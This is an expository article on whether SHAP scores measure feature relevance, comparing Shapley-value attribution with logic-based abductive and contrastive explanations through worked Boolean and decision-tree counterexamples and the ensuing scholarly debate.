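# Logic-based counterexamples to SHAP scores as measures of feature relevance

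## SHAP scores and abductive explanations

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is one of the most widely used methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. It assigns each input feature a number, positive or negative, meant to express how much that feature moved the model's output from its average. The numbers come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. A smaller, logic-based line of research explains predictions by finding minimal sets of features whose values alone guarantee the output.

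The two approaches can differ on which features matter. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva (2023) constructed small classifiers in which a feature that belongs to no such minimal set gets a nonzero score, and others in which a feature that belongs to one gets a score of zero. Researchers still dispute what follows from these examples, and much of the dispute depends on what each approach computes.

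A classifier is a function κ that takes a list of feature values (x1, …, xm) and returns a class. The dispute began with the simplest case, in which the features and the class all take the value 0 or 1. An instance is a particular input a = (a1, …, am) together with its prediction κ(a). Each explanation is for a single instance, so a feature can matter for one prediction and not for another by the same classifier.

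Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a classifier that admits or rejects university applicants based on four yes/no features: prior work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and meeting the expected grade average. It admits an applicant who has all four. One way to explain that decision is to give each feature a score. Another is to point out that work experience and good grades are enough, since the classifier admits everyone who has both. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call the first approach feature attribution and the second feature selection.

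### Scoring every feature

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a characteristic function v, which gives a number v(S) to every set S of players. Such a set is a coalition, and v(S) is its worth. The Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is a weight, and it has a simple reading: if the players arrive one by one in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution on arrival, over all possible orders.

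Lloyd Shapley, who published the formula in 1953, derived it from conditions that a fair division ought to meet. In the form now usual there are four:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the full set, v(N), given that the empty coalition is worth 0.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal values.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
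- Additivity: a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each.

Only one formula satisfies all four axioms. Shapley's own list was shorter because his efficiency condition already forces a null player's value to zero. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, that condition covers any group of players that accounts for the whole worth of the game. In either form, the axioms specify how to divide the worth of coalitions but don't specify what that worth should be. Applying them to a classifier therefore requires choosing v first, and a different v generally gives different scores.

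The choice that became standard goes back to Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. They were reacting to methods that hid one feature at a time and watched whether the prediction moved. Take "x1 OR x2" with both inputs at 1. Hide x1 and the answer is still certainly 1; hide x2 instead and the same holds. A method of that kind concludes that neither input contributed anything. To avoid this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko looked at every subset of features. They took the players to be the features and the worth of a coalition to be the model's average output when one fixes the coalition's features to the instance's values and lets the others range over all their values with equal weight:

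v(S) = the average of κ(x) over all inputs x with xi = ai for every i in S.

This is the expected-value game under uniform inputs. In the OR example the average is 3/4 when nothing is fixed and 1 as soon as either feature is, so each feature gets 1/8, and the two scores together make up the distance from 3/4 to 1. (The empty coalition is worth 3/4 here, where the efficiency axiom wants 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko subtract the overall average from every v(S). The formula uses only differences, so the scores stay the same, and they add up to the prediction minus the average.)

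Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP and the software in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form and argued that the Shapley value is the only member of that family with certain desirable properties. They defined the worth of S as the model's expected output conditional on the values of the features in S. In the marginal version, the remaining features vary as they do in the data overall, regardless of the values in S. The two versions differ when features are correlated. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most widely used software packages compute the marginal version. Under uniform inputs the features are independent and the two versions coincide, so the small examples in this debate do not depend on which one is used.

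The counterexamples depend on exact arithmetic, so in what follows a SHAP score is the exact Shapley value of a feature in the expected-value game. The SHAP tool usually estimates this value. One of its methods, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on sampled coalitions. Estimation is useful because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, and exact computation is #P-hard in general, which theorists regard as beyond NP-hardness. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verified SHAP* that exact scores are easy to compute for decision trees and additive models but remain impractical for most neural networks. Their algorithm narrows guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's scores until the two meet, which still takes exponential time in the worst case.

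The SHAP tool's estimates can differ widely from the exact SHAP scores. Huang and Marques-Silva computed both for 3,200 instances, using decision trees trained on six public datasets, and the tool's estimates put every pair of features in the correct order for only 113 of them. This result counts against the tool, but their more consequential argument concerns the exact scores, which better estimation would not change.

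### Selecting features that suffice

The logical approach asks which features one would have to hold fixed to be sure of the prediction. A set S of features is a weak abductive explanation of an instance if every input that agrees with the instance on S gets the same prediction:

for all inputs x: if xi = ai for every i in S, then κ(x) = κ(a).

Fixing more features preserves the guarantee, so any set that contains a weak abductive explanation is also one. The set of all features is trivially a weak abductive explanation. An abductive explanation (AXp) is therefore defined as a minimal weak abductive explanation, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee.

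Shih and colleagues introduced this notion for classifiers under the name "prime-implicant explanation", or PI-explanation, after the corresponding concept in Boolean logic. In the same year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same notion, the abductive explanation, through abductive reasoning, which seeks hypotheses that entail an observation, and applied it to neural networks. Others call it a "sufficient reason".

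To find one AXp, an algorithm starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time. After each attempt, an automated reasoner checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. If they don't, the algorithm puts the feature back. One pass is enough, but an instance can have several AXps, and the order of the attempts determines which one is found. The admitted applicant with all four qualifications has three AXps: {work experience, grades}, {work experience, first application, exam} and {first application, exam, grades}.

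A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they are allowed to vary while the rest stay fixed. It explains why the classifier did not give another class, whereas an AXp explains why it gave this one. For the same applicant, reversing any single feature still leads to admission, but reversing two leads to rejection for five of the six possible pairs. The exception is first application and exam, because work experience and grades then stay unchanged.

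These two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the AXps of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. Their proof rests on a theorem about diagnosing faulty systems that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s. The idea is that if a set S of fixed features shares no feature with some CXp, all the features of that CXp are free to vary, so the prediction can change and S does not guarantee it. Conversely, if S does not guarantee the prediction, some change to the features outside S alters it, so those features must contain a CXp, which shares no feature with S. The sets that guarantee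 the prediction are therefore the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal ones are the AXps.

It follows that a feature appears in some AXp exactly when it appears in some CXp. If feature i belongs to an AXp, some CXp must share only i with that AXp, since otherwise i could be dropped from the AXp. The same reasoning works in the opposite direction. Relevance is therefore the same for "why" and "why not" explanations, and its definition would look arbitrary if it weren't. In the same paper, Ignatiev and colleagues also reported experiments in which contrastive explanations correlated strongly with the SHAP tool's output, so it was not obvious that the logical approach and SHAP would conflict.

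The definitions of relevance are those of Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. For a given instance, a feature is

- relevant if it belongs to at least one AXp,
- irrelevant if it belongs to none,
- necessary if it belongs to all of them.

A single test shows whether a feature is necessary. If the prediction can change while every other feature is held fixed, the feature is in every AXp. Relevance has no such simple test in general. Huang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature's value rises.

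Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) stress in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that irrelevance is a demanding condition. If a set of features guarantees the prediction, it must still do so without any one of its irrelevant features. The sufficiency function σ assigns a set of features S the value 1 if S is a weak abductive explanation and 0 otherwise. A feature is therefore irrelevant exactly when adding it to a set never changes σ. Since σ assigns a number to every set of features, it could serve as a characteristic function, and later proposals use it as one.

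### One classifier, explained both ways

Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the difference with a classifier on three features:

κ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3).

The classifier outputs x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0, so x1 determines which of the other two features has an effect. The average output over all eight inputs is 1/2. For two instances and each set of features, the table gives the average output when those features are fixed to the instance's values, and whether fixing them guarantees the prediction.

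| Fixed features | Average at (1,0,1), predicted 0 | Guarantees 0? | Average at (1,1,1), predicted 1 | Guarantees 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | no |
| {1} | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | no |
| {2} | 1/4 | no | 3/4 | no |
| {3} | 3/4 | no | 3/4 | no |
| {1,2} | 0 | yes | 1 | yes |
| {1,3} | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | no |
| {2,3} | 1/2 | no | 1 | yes |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | yes | 1 | yes |

The averages are the values of the expected-value game, and the yes/no columns give the sufficiency function. When the outputs are 0 and 1, the averages determine the yes/no columns. A set guarantees the prediction exactly when its average equals the prediction, because outputs can average to 0 or 1 only if they are all the same.

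The instance is (1,0,1). With three features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 to joining the empty coalition, 1/6 to joining each coalition of one, and 1/3 to joining the coalition of two. Each line below covers the four coalitions a feature can join, in order from the empty one to the pair of other features.

- Feature 1: 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/3 × (−1/2) = −1/4
- Feature 2: 1/3 × (−1/4) + 1/6 × (−1/2) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/3 × (−1/2) = −3/8
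- Feature 3: 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 0 = +1/8

The scores add up to −1/2, which is the prediction, 0, minus the average output, 1/2. Features 1 and 2 lower the output towards the prediction, feature 2 by more, and feature 3 raises it, away from the prediction.

Only {1,2} and the full set of features guarantee the output 0. The full set is not minimal, so {1,2} is the only AXp. It gives the rule "if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, predict 0". The CXps are {1} and {2}, since changing either value alone changes the output to 1. The only minimal set that hits both CXps is {1,2}, as duality requires. Features 1 and 2 are necessary, while feature 3 is irrelevant even though its SHAP score is +1/8.

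That eighth comes from two coalitions. When no feature is fixed, fixing x3 = 1 raises the average from 1/2 to 3/4; when only feature 2 is fixed, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. In both cases x1 is free, so half of the inputs in the average have x1 = 0, where the classifier outputs x3. Once x1 is fixed to 1, fixing x3 does not change the average. Huang and Marques-Silva note more generally that once a coalition guarantees the prediction, fixing more features cannot change its average, so every nonzero contribution to a SHAP score comes from a feature joining a coalition that does not guarantee the prediction.

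At (1,1,1), where the classifier predicts 1, the same calculation gives 0 for feature 1, 3/8 for feature 2 and 1/8 for feature 3. The AXps are {1,2} and {2,3}. The second can leave the switch free because when x2 and x3 are both 1, the output is 1 whatever the switch's value. The CXps are {2} and {1,3}. So all three features are relevant, and feature 2 is necessary.

Here the mismatch is in feature 1, which is relevant but has a SHAP score of zero. The score is zero because two nonzero contributions cancel, so feature 1 is not a null player in the expected-value game. Adding it to {2} raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, because x2 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 only if the switch selects x2. Adding it to {3} lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, because the switch then selects x2, which is not fixed, instead of x3, which is known to be 1. Both changes have weight 1/6, and the other two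 contributions of feature 1 are zero. Huang and Marques-Silva count both this zero and the +1/8 for feature 3 at (1,0,1) as faults in the SHAP scores.

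## The case that SHAP scores mislead

Calling these two scores faults presupposes a view of what a feature's score should express. Huang and Marques-Silva hold that, for any instance, a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant:

φ(i) = 0 ⇔ feature i is irrelevant.

An irrelevant feature should thus get neither credit nor blame for the prediction, and every relevant feature should get some.

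Huang and Marques-Silva came to this view in their February 2023 preprint, while testing how closely the SHAP tool's output follows the exact SHAP scores. When the tool's output proved inaccurate, they listed all the AXps of a prediction as another way to find out which features matter, and noticed that the exact scores also disagreed with the AXps. They then searched systematically through small Boolean functions for more such disagreements.

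Létoffé and colleagues have since defined SHAP scores as "misleading" whenever they violate this condition. In this literature, then, "misleading" describes a mathematical property of the scores and doesn't mean that anyone who read them made a wrong decision.

### Why irrelevant features should score zero

An irrelevant feature appears in no AXp and therefore, by duality, in no CXp. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude from this that irrelevant features are "never necessary, neither to keep nor to change the prediction".

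Researchers on abductive reasoning have used relevance in this sense since the 1990s, before it was applied to SHAP scores. In the theory of Boolean functions, an irrelevant feature corresponds to an inessential, or "dummy", variable of the sufficiency function.

Huang and Marques-Silva also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two otherwise equal explanations is preferable. A set of features that guarantees the prediction still guarantees it without the irrelevant ones, so keeping them only makes the explanation longer. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) add in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that without a demand for minimality, one could explain every prediction by citing all the features.

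This is a good reason to leave an irrelevant feature out of a sufficient set, but a weaker reason to give it a score of zero, because a score need not summarize sufficient sets. The critics connect the two with a further premise, which is central to much of the dispute: feature attribution and feature selection both measure what features contribute to explanations, so their results ought to agree.

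A third argument concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs close to the instance that the classifier puts in a different class. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) measure closeness by the number of features that differ. They call an adversarial example minimal if changing only some of those features would not be enough to change the class. They prove that a feature is changed in some minimal adversarial example exactly when it is relevant. In the three-feature example at (1,0,1), no minimal adversarial example changes x3, even though x3 has a nonzero SHAP score.

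The result gives relevance a practical meaning, since anyone looking for the smallest change that fools the classifier can leave the irrelevant features unchanged. But it adds little independent support, because the features that differ in a minimal adversarial example of this kind form a CXp, so the theorem restates the duality in terms of robustness. The result also depends on counting changed features, which suits discrete features better than real-valued ones.

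The last argument tests SHAP against claims made by its forerunners. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero, and that any effect a feature has on the output will show in its contribution. Huang and Marques-Silva take these words in their ordinary sense, so a feature that can neither secure nor change a prediction has no influence on it. Yet some such features get nonzero SHAP scores, and some features that can do both get zero.

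The critics acknowledge that the 2010 paper never formally defines "influence". Its sentence about zero contributions paraphrases the null-player axiom, under which "no influence" means adding nothing to any coalition of the expected-value game. The sentence is true in that sense, and the counterexamples do not refute it, because their irrelevant features do add something to some coalitions. The axioms also allow a player that is not null to get zero, which happens whenever its contributions cancel. So the critics are challenging the ordinary reading of the scores, which is likely the one most users have in mind, and have found no error in the mathematics of the Shapley value.

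In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva considered the objection that the scores might measure something other than relevance. They replied that they could think of no meaning for the scores under which examples like theirs would not mislead. They also considered whether a different definition of minimality would help, such as accepting only the explanations with the fewest features. But the smallest AXps are still AXps, so a feature that is irrelevant under the original definition remains irrelevant under this one.

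### Five ways in which scores and relevance can disagree

The February 2023 preprint gives examples of four kinds of disagreement, which Huang and Marques-Silva call issues I1 to I4. They later added I5. The definitions compare the absolute values of scores because the sign gives only the direction in which a feature moves the average.

| Issue | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | Irrelevant(i) and φ(i) ≠ 0 |
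| I2 | An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | Irrelevant(i), Relevant(j) and \|φ(i)\| > \|φ(j)\| |
| I3 | A relevant feature has a score of zero | Relevant(i) and φ(i) = 0 |
| I4 | An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score while a relevant one has zero | Irrelevant(i), φ(i) ≠ 0, Relevant(j) and φ(j) = 0 |
| I5 | An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | Irrelevant(i) and \|φ(i)\| > \|φ(j)\| for every other feature j |

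An instance with issue I4 also has I1, I2 and I3. An instance with I5 also has I1 and I2, because a non-constant classifier always has at least one relevant feature.

Some of the issues could do more harm than others. A small nonzero score for an irrelevant feature may be harmless if all the relevant features rank above it. The preprint argues that people who use the scores care mainly about the order of the features, and on that view I2, I4 and I5 are the serious issues.

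Huang and Marques-Silva give a function and an instance for each issue except I2, which the I5 example also shows. The scores are listed in the same order as the features.

| Issue | Function | Instance and prediction | Relevant features | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | x1 AND (x2 OR x3) | (0,0,1), 0 | 1 | −0.417, −0.042, 0.083 |
| I3 | (x1 AND NOT x3) OR (x2 AND x3) | (1,1,1), 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.125, 0.375, 0 |
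| I4 | (x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3) OR (x1 AND x3 AND NOT x4) OR (x2 AND x3 AND x4) | (0,0,1,1), 0 | 1, 2, 4 | −0.125, −0.333, 0.083, 0 |
| I5 | x4 AND (exactly two of x1, x2, x3 are 1) | (1,1,1,1), 0 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.120, −0.120, −0.120, 0.172 |

In the I1 example, x1 = 0 determines the prediction on its own. Feature 3 gets a positive score because fixing x3 = 1 makes the OR true, which raises the average output as long as x1 is free. Still, feature 1 has by far the largest score, so a user who looked only at the top of the ranking would not be misled.

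The I3 example is the three-feature classifier from before with its features renumbered, so that x3 is now the switch.

The I4 example is more troubling. When x3 = 1, feature 4 determines whether the output is x1 or x2. The AXps are {1,2} and {2,4}, so one of the two ways to guarantee the prediction relies on feature 4. Yet feature 4 scores zero because its nonzero contributions cancel in pairs: +1/8 when it joins {1} and −1/8 when it joins {2}, and +1/4 when it joins {1,3} and −1/4 when it joins {2,3}. Feature 3 appears in no AXp but scores 1/12.

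Huang and Marques-Silva built each of the four functions by adding one or two features that switch between simpler functions. They used the same method to prove that such examples exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features.

### An irrelevant feature with the top score

The scores in the I5 example are easy to work out by hand. The classifier outputs 1 when x4 = 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. It predicts 0 at (1,1,1,1) because all three are 1.

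Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 to 1 guarantees the prediction, whatever x4 is. No smaller set does, because changing any one of the three to 0 while x4 = 1 gives an output of 1. The only AXp is therefore {1,2,3}, the CXps are {1}, {2} and {3}, and feature 4 is irrelevant.

Features 1, 2 and 3 play identical roles, so the average output depends only on how many of them are in the coalition and whether feature 4 is in it.

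| Number of features 1–3 in the coalition | Average without feature 4 | Average with feature 4 | Contribution of feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/4 to joining the empty coalition, 1/12 to joining each coalition of one or of two, and 1/4 to joining the coalition of three. Feature 4 can join three coalitions of one and three coalitions of two, so each row of the table has a total weight of 1/4:

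φ(4) = 1/4 × (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) = 11/64 ≈ 0.172.

Feature 1 makes a nonzero contribution to only four coalitions:

- Joining the empty coalition raises the average from 3/16 to 1/4, which gives 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64.
- Joining {4} raises it from 3/8 to 1/2, which gives 1/12 × 1/8 = 1/96.
- Joining {2,3} lowers it from 1/4 to 0, which gives 1/12 × (−1/4) = −1/48.
- Joining {2,3,4} lowers it from 1/2 to 0, which gives 1/4 × (−1/2) = −1/8.

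The sum is −23/192 ≈ −0.120, and features 2 and 3 get the same score. The four scores add up to −3/16, which is the prediction, 0, minus the average output, 3/16.

One of two reasons feature 4 ranks highest is that its contributions never cancel. The output is always 0 when x4 = 0, so fixing x4 = 1 removes those zeros and doubles the average output in every coalition that leaves at least one of the other features free.

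The other reason is that features 1, 2 and 3 split the credit for their joint effect. The average drops to 0 only when the last of the three joins, and each of them is last in a third of the arrival orders. Together they score −23/64, about twice the size of feature 4's 11/64, but each one's share is smaller than feature 4's score. When only two relevant features split the credit, they outrank the irrelevant one. For the function "x3 AND (exactly one of x1, x2 is 1)" at (1,1,1), the irrelevant feature 3 scores 1/6 and the relevant features −5/24 each. The top rank in the I5 example thus comes partly from the way the Shapley value divides credit among features that are all needed, but a user who sees only a ranking of single features can still be misled.

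Feature 4 does matter at other inputs. At (0,1,1,1), which differs from the instance only in x1, the output is 1, and changing x4 would turn it back to 0. The expected-value game includes such inputs, whereas relevance concerns only what can keep or change the prediction at (1,1,1,1).

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that paying attention to the signs of SHAP scores would not remove the problem. Features 1, 2 and 3 have negative scores, which point towards the prediction of 0, and feature 4 has a positive score, so a careful reader would not take feature 4 as a reason for the prediction. But the positive score suggests that feature 4 works against the prediction, when no CXp contains it and so it is never needed to change the prediction either. They also found cases among the functions on four features in which an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one and both scores have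 the same sign.

They also argue that Shapley's formula is sound and that the fault lies in the game to which it is applied. In the games for which Shapley designed his value, any group of players may form a coalition. When the aim is to explain a prediction, they argue, some sets of features should not count.

But not every change of game would help. Some versions of SHAP give the free features fixed reference values, called a baseline, instead of averaging over their possible values. Huang and Marques-Silva reported, without giving figures, that baselines produced issues far more often than averaging did in their initial experiments with Boolean classifiers.

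### A decision tree whose only relevant feature scores zero

In the I5 example, the relevant features all have nonzero scores. *Explainability Is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) presents a decision tree in which at least one relevant feature has a score of zero. Features x1 and x2 take the values 0 and 1, x3 takes 0, 1 and 2, and the classes are 0, 1, 4 and 7. The instance is (1,1,2), and the prediction is 1.

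The tree predicts class 1 whenever x1 = 1. Of the six inputs with x1 = 0, four give class 0, including both with x3 = 2. Of the other two, the one with x2 = 0 gives class 4 and the one with x2 = 1 gives class 7. The class is therefore 1 exactly when x1 = 1, so one can see from the tree itself, without any theory of explanations, that features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. In formal terms, {1} is the only AXp and the only CXp.

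The averages, which Létoffé and colleagues set out in full, treat the class labels as numbers:

| Fixed features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 17/12 |
| {2} | 5/3 |
| {3} | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 1/2 |
| any set containing 1 | 1 |

Fixing feature 1 always brings the average to 1. This lowers it from 17/12 in one case and from 5/3 in another, and raises it from 1/2 in the remaining two. With the Shapley weights, the four contributions are −5/36, −4/36, +3/36 and +6/36. They sum to 0, so feature 1 gets a score of 0 even though it is the only relevant feature.

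Features 2 and 3 can contribute only while feature 1 is free. Fixing x2 = 1 when nothing else is fixed raises the average by 1/4, because it keeps the input with class 7 and excludes the one with class 4. Its other contributions are zero, so feature 2 scores 1/12 ≈ 0.083. Fixing x3 = 2 excludes both of those inputs. It lowers the average by 11/12 when nothing else is fixed and by 7/6 when feature 2 is fixed, so feature 3 scores −1/2.

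A person who used these scores to decide what to check would start with feature 3, go on to feature 2 and never reach feature 1, even though changing x1 is the only way to change this prediction. The ranking is therefore badly misleading if an explanation is meant to direct attention to what the prediction depends on.

The cancellation depends on the numbers chosen for the classes. It requires some outputs below the predicted value and some above it, as with 0, 4 and 7. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, acknowledge that earlier examples could seem somewhat artificial because of the classes selected.

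### Publication and the call for reassessment

The argument reached print slowly. After the February 2023 preprint, Huang and Marques-Silva submitted *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* to NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, which rejected it. They disclose the rejection in the paper, note that Lundberg and Lee published their work on SHAP at the same conference, and recommend that readers look at the public reviews. The rejection does not affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

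Other versions followed in the same year. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* replied to objections and added classifiers with more than two classes. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, listed explanation by Shapley values among three myths about explainable AI, along with the beliefs that simple models such as decision trees are interpretable by nature and that one can reliably find sufficient sets of features without examining the model.

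The case reached a wider audience in July 2024, when *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, published an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. A month later, the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* published *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), an invited talk at a July 2026 conference on knowledge representation, went through the flaws of Shapley values again. Marques-Silva is an author of every work in this sequence, usually with Huang. Readers can check the examples themselves, but in these works the judgement that they show a fault comes from one small group.

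Marques-Silva and Huang warned in 2023 that using Shapley-based explanations in high-risk domains, such as medical diagnosis, will inevitably lead people to give weight to unimportant features and overlook important ones, with grave consequences.

In April 2026 Létoffé and colleagues went further and called for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on the SHAP tool. They quote a 2025 defence of SHAP that cites its use in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper, and reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". Other researchers have suggested that domain experts should check the tool's output. Létoffé and colleagues consider this error-prone for complex models, where an expert cannot easily tell which features a prediction depends on.

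The word "inevitably" is too strong for these examples, which prove that SHAP scores can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. The number of published conclusions this puts in doubt depends on how often such rankings occur in the models people use, and on whether those conclusions rely on the ranking of features for single predictions.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no sound theory can survive a single counterexample, so anyone who wants to rely on SHAP scores should identify the families of classifiers for which the scores are guaranteed not to mislead. This demand is reasonable for safety-critical systems, whose users need to know whether they can trust an explanation before they act on it. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva described finding such families as an open research topic.

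## The case that SHAP scores answer a different question

The demand for classifiers on which SHAP scores never mislead assumes that the scores should track relevance. In the February 2023 preprint, Huang and Marques-Silva presented this as a basic expectation of Shapley values and did not derive it from Shapley's axioms. The obvious objection is that the expectation is wrong, because SHAP divides up the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output, and a feature can move the expected output without belonging to any AXp. On this view, SHAP scores and AXps answer different questions, and the counterexamples show only that the answers can differ.

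The definition of the scores supports the rebuttal. By the efficiency axiom, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates it, the contributions add up to the prediction minus the model's expected value. In the classifier where an irrelevant feature has the top score, the average output is 3/16 and the prediction is 0. A full account of how 3/16 becomes 0 has to include x4 = 1, because this rules out half of the inputs, all of which have output 0.

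This argument is known mainly from the writing of SHAP's critics, and it is hard to find a long defence of it in print. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva list it among the possible criticisms of their work, saying that feature attribution and feature selection might be unrelated measures of importance, in which case a mismatch between them is not a problem in itself. They say that some of the criticisms on their list are comments they had received on earlier reports, but they don't say which ones or who made them. No paper-length rebuttal of their 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM* seems to have appeared. The 2025 defence that Létoffé and colleagues quote appeals to SHAP's record in published research instead.

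*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey by other researchers, accepts both the distinction and the criticism. It separates logic-based explanations, which identify features that are enough to preserve or change the output, from Shapley-based ones, which measure how much each feature contributes. The rebuttal depends on this distinction. But the survey also lists misleading importance scores "under certain model structures" among the limitations of Shapley-based methods, and it cites Marques-Silva and Huang without disputing their result.

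The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms, and some people in online discussions offer this as another defence of SHAP scores. It doesn't answer the critics, who accept the axioms but object to the game to which SHAP applies the rule.

### Null players in the two games

Both sides accept the null-player axiom, which assigns zero to a feature with no influence, but "no influence" means something different in each game.

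If a classifier is Boolean and every input has a probability above zero, then every null player in the expected-value game is irrelevant. Suppose instead that feature i is relevant, so it belongs to some AXp A. Fixing the features in A guarantees the prediction, so v(A) = κ(a). Fixing only those in A \ {i} does not guarantee it, so at least one input in that average has the other output, and v(A \ {i}) ≠ κ(a). Adding i to the coalition A \ {i} therefore changes its value, so i is not a null player.

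The converse fails, because an irrelevant feature need not be a null player. For x1 OR x2 at (0,1), the value x2 = 1 guarantees the output, so {2} is the only AXp and feature 1 is irrelevant. But fixing x1 = 0 alone lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2, so feature 1 is not a null player. Its SHAP score is −1/8.

In the sufficiency game, the null players are exactly the irrelevant features. A relevant feature raises a set's worth from 0 to 1 when it completes an AXp. If a set guarantees the prediction, removing an irrelevant feature from it doesn't change that.

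Each side's measure therefore satisfies the null player axiom in its own game. The counterexamples show that the two games have different null players, not that either measure violates the axiom.

Under uniform inputs, one can also say which features are null players in the expected-value game: those that the classifier ignores at every input. When feature i is free, half of the inputs in the average have xi = ai and half have the opposite value. It follows that

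v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = ½ × [average output with xi = ai − average output with xi flipped],

where both averages keep the features in S at the instance's values. A feature's contribution is therefore half the average difference that its value makes. If i is a null player, this difference is zero for every S. Letting S contain all the other features shows that flipping xi makes no difference at the instance itself. Now free one other feature, j. The average covers the instance and the input with xj flipped, and since the difference is zero at the first, it must be zero at the second too. Freeing more features in the same way extends the result to every input.

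"No influence" therefore has two meanings. In the expected-value game, it means that the classifier never uses the feature, while in the sufficiency game it means that the feature isn't part of any minimal set of feature values that guarantees this particular prediction.

SHAP scores and AXps both depend on how the model treats inputs other than the instance. If a set of features is an AXp, every input that shares the instance's values on those features gets the same prediction. The expected-value game averages the model's output over the inputs that match the instance on a coalition's features, while the sufficiency game gives the coalition a worth of 0 if even one of those inputs gets a different prediction.

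The first result, that null players are irrelevant, depends on the model having only two output values. For example, a model might have one feature, whose three equally likely values give the outputs 0, 1 and 2. If the prediction is 1, fixing the feature leaves the average output at 1. The model's only feature is then relevant but a null player in the expected-value game.

### Why irrelevant features get nonzero scores

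If flipping xi never changed the output, every contribution of feature i would be zero. So if feature i has a nonzero SHAP score, flipping xi must change the output at some input. If the feature is irrelevant, that input cannot be the instance, because {i} would then be a CXp.

An irrelevant feature i can affect the output only at inputs where the other features that differ from the instance could change the prediction without it. Suppose that flipping xi changes the output at some input x, and let D be the set of other features on which x differs from the instance. Either x or its flipped version has an output other than κ(a), so letting the features in D ∪ {i} vary can change the prediction. D ∪ {i} therefore contains a CXp, and since i is irrelevant, that CXp lies within D.

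In the three-feature classifier at (1,0,1), for example, x3 makes a difference only when x1 = 0, and {1} is a CXp. Both sides agree on this, but they disagree about whether inputs with x1 = 0 should count when explaining a prediction for an input with x1 = 1. A defender of SHAP can say that these inputs have to count because the scores start from an average that includes them, and a critic can reply that this is a reason not to start from that average.

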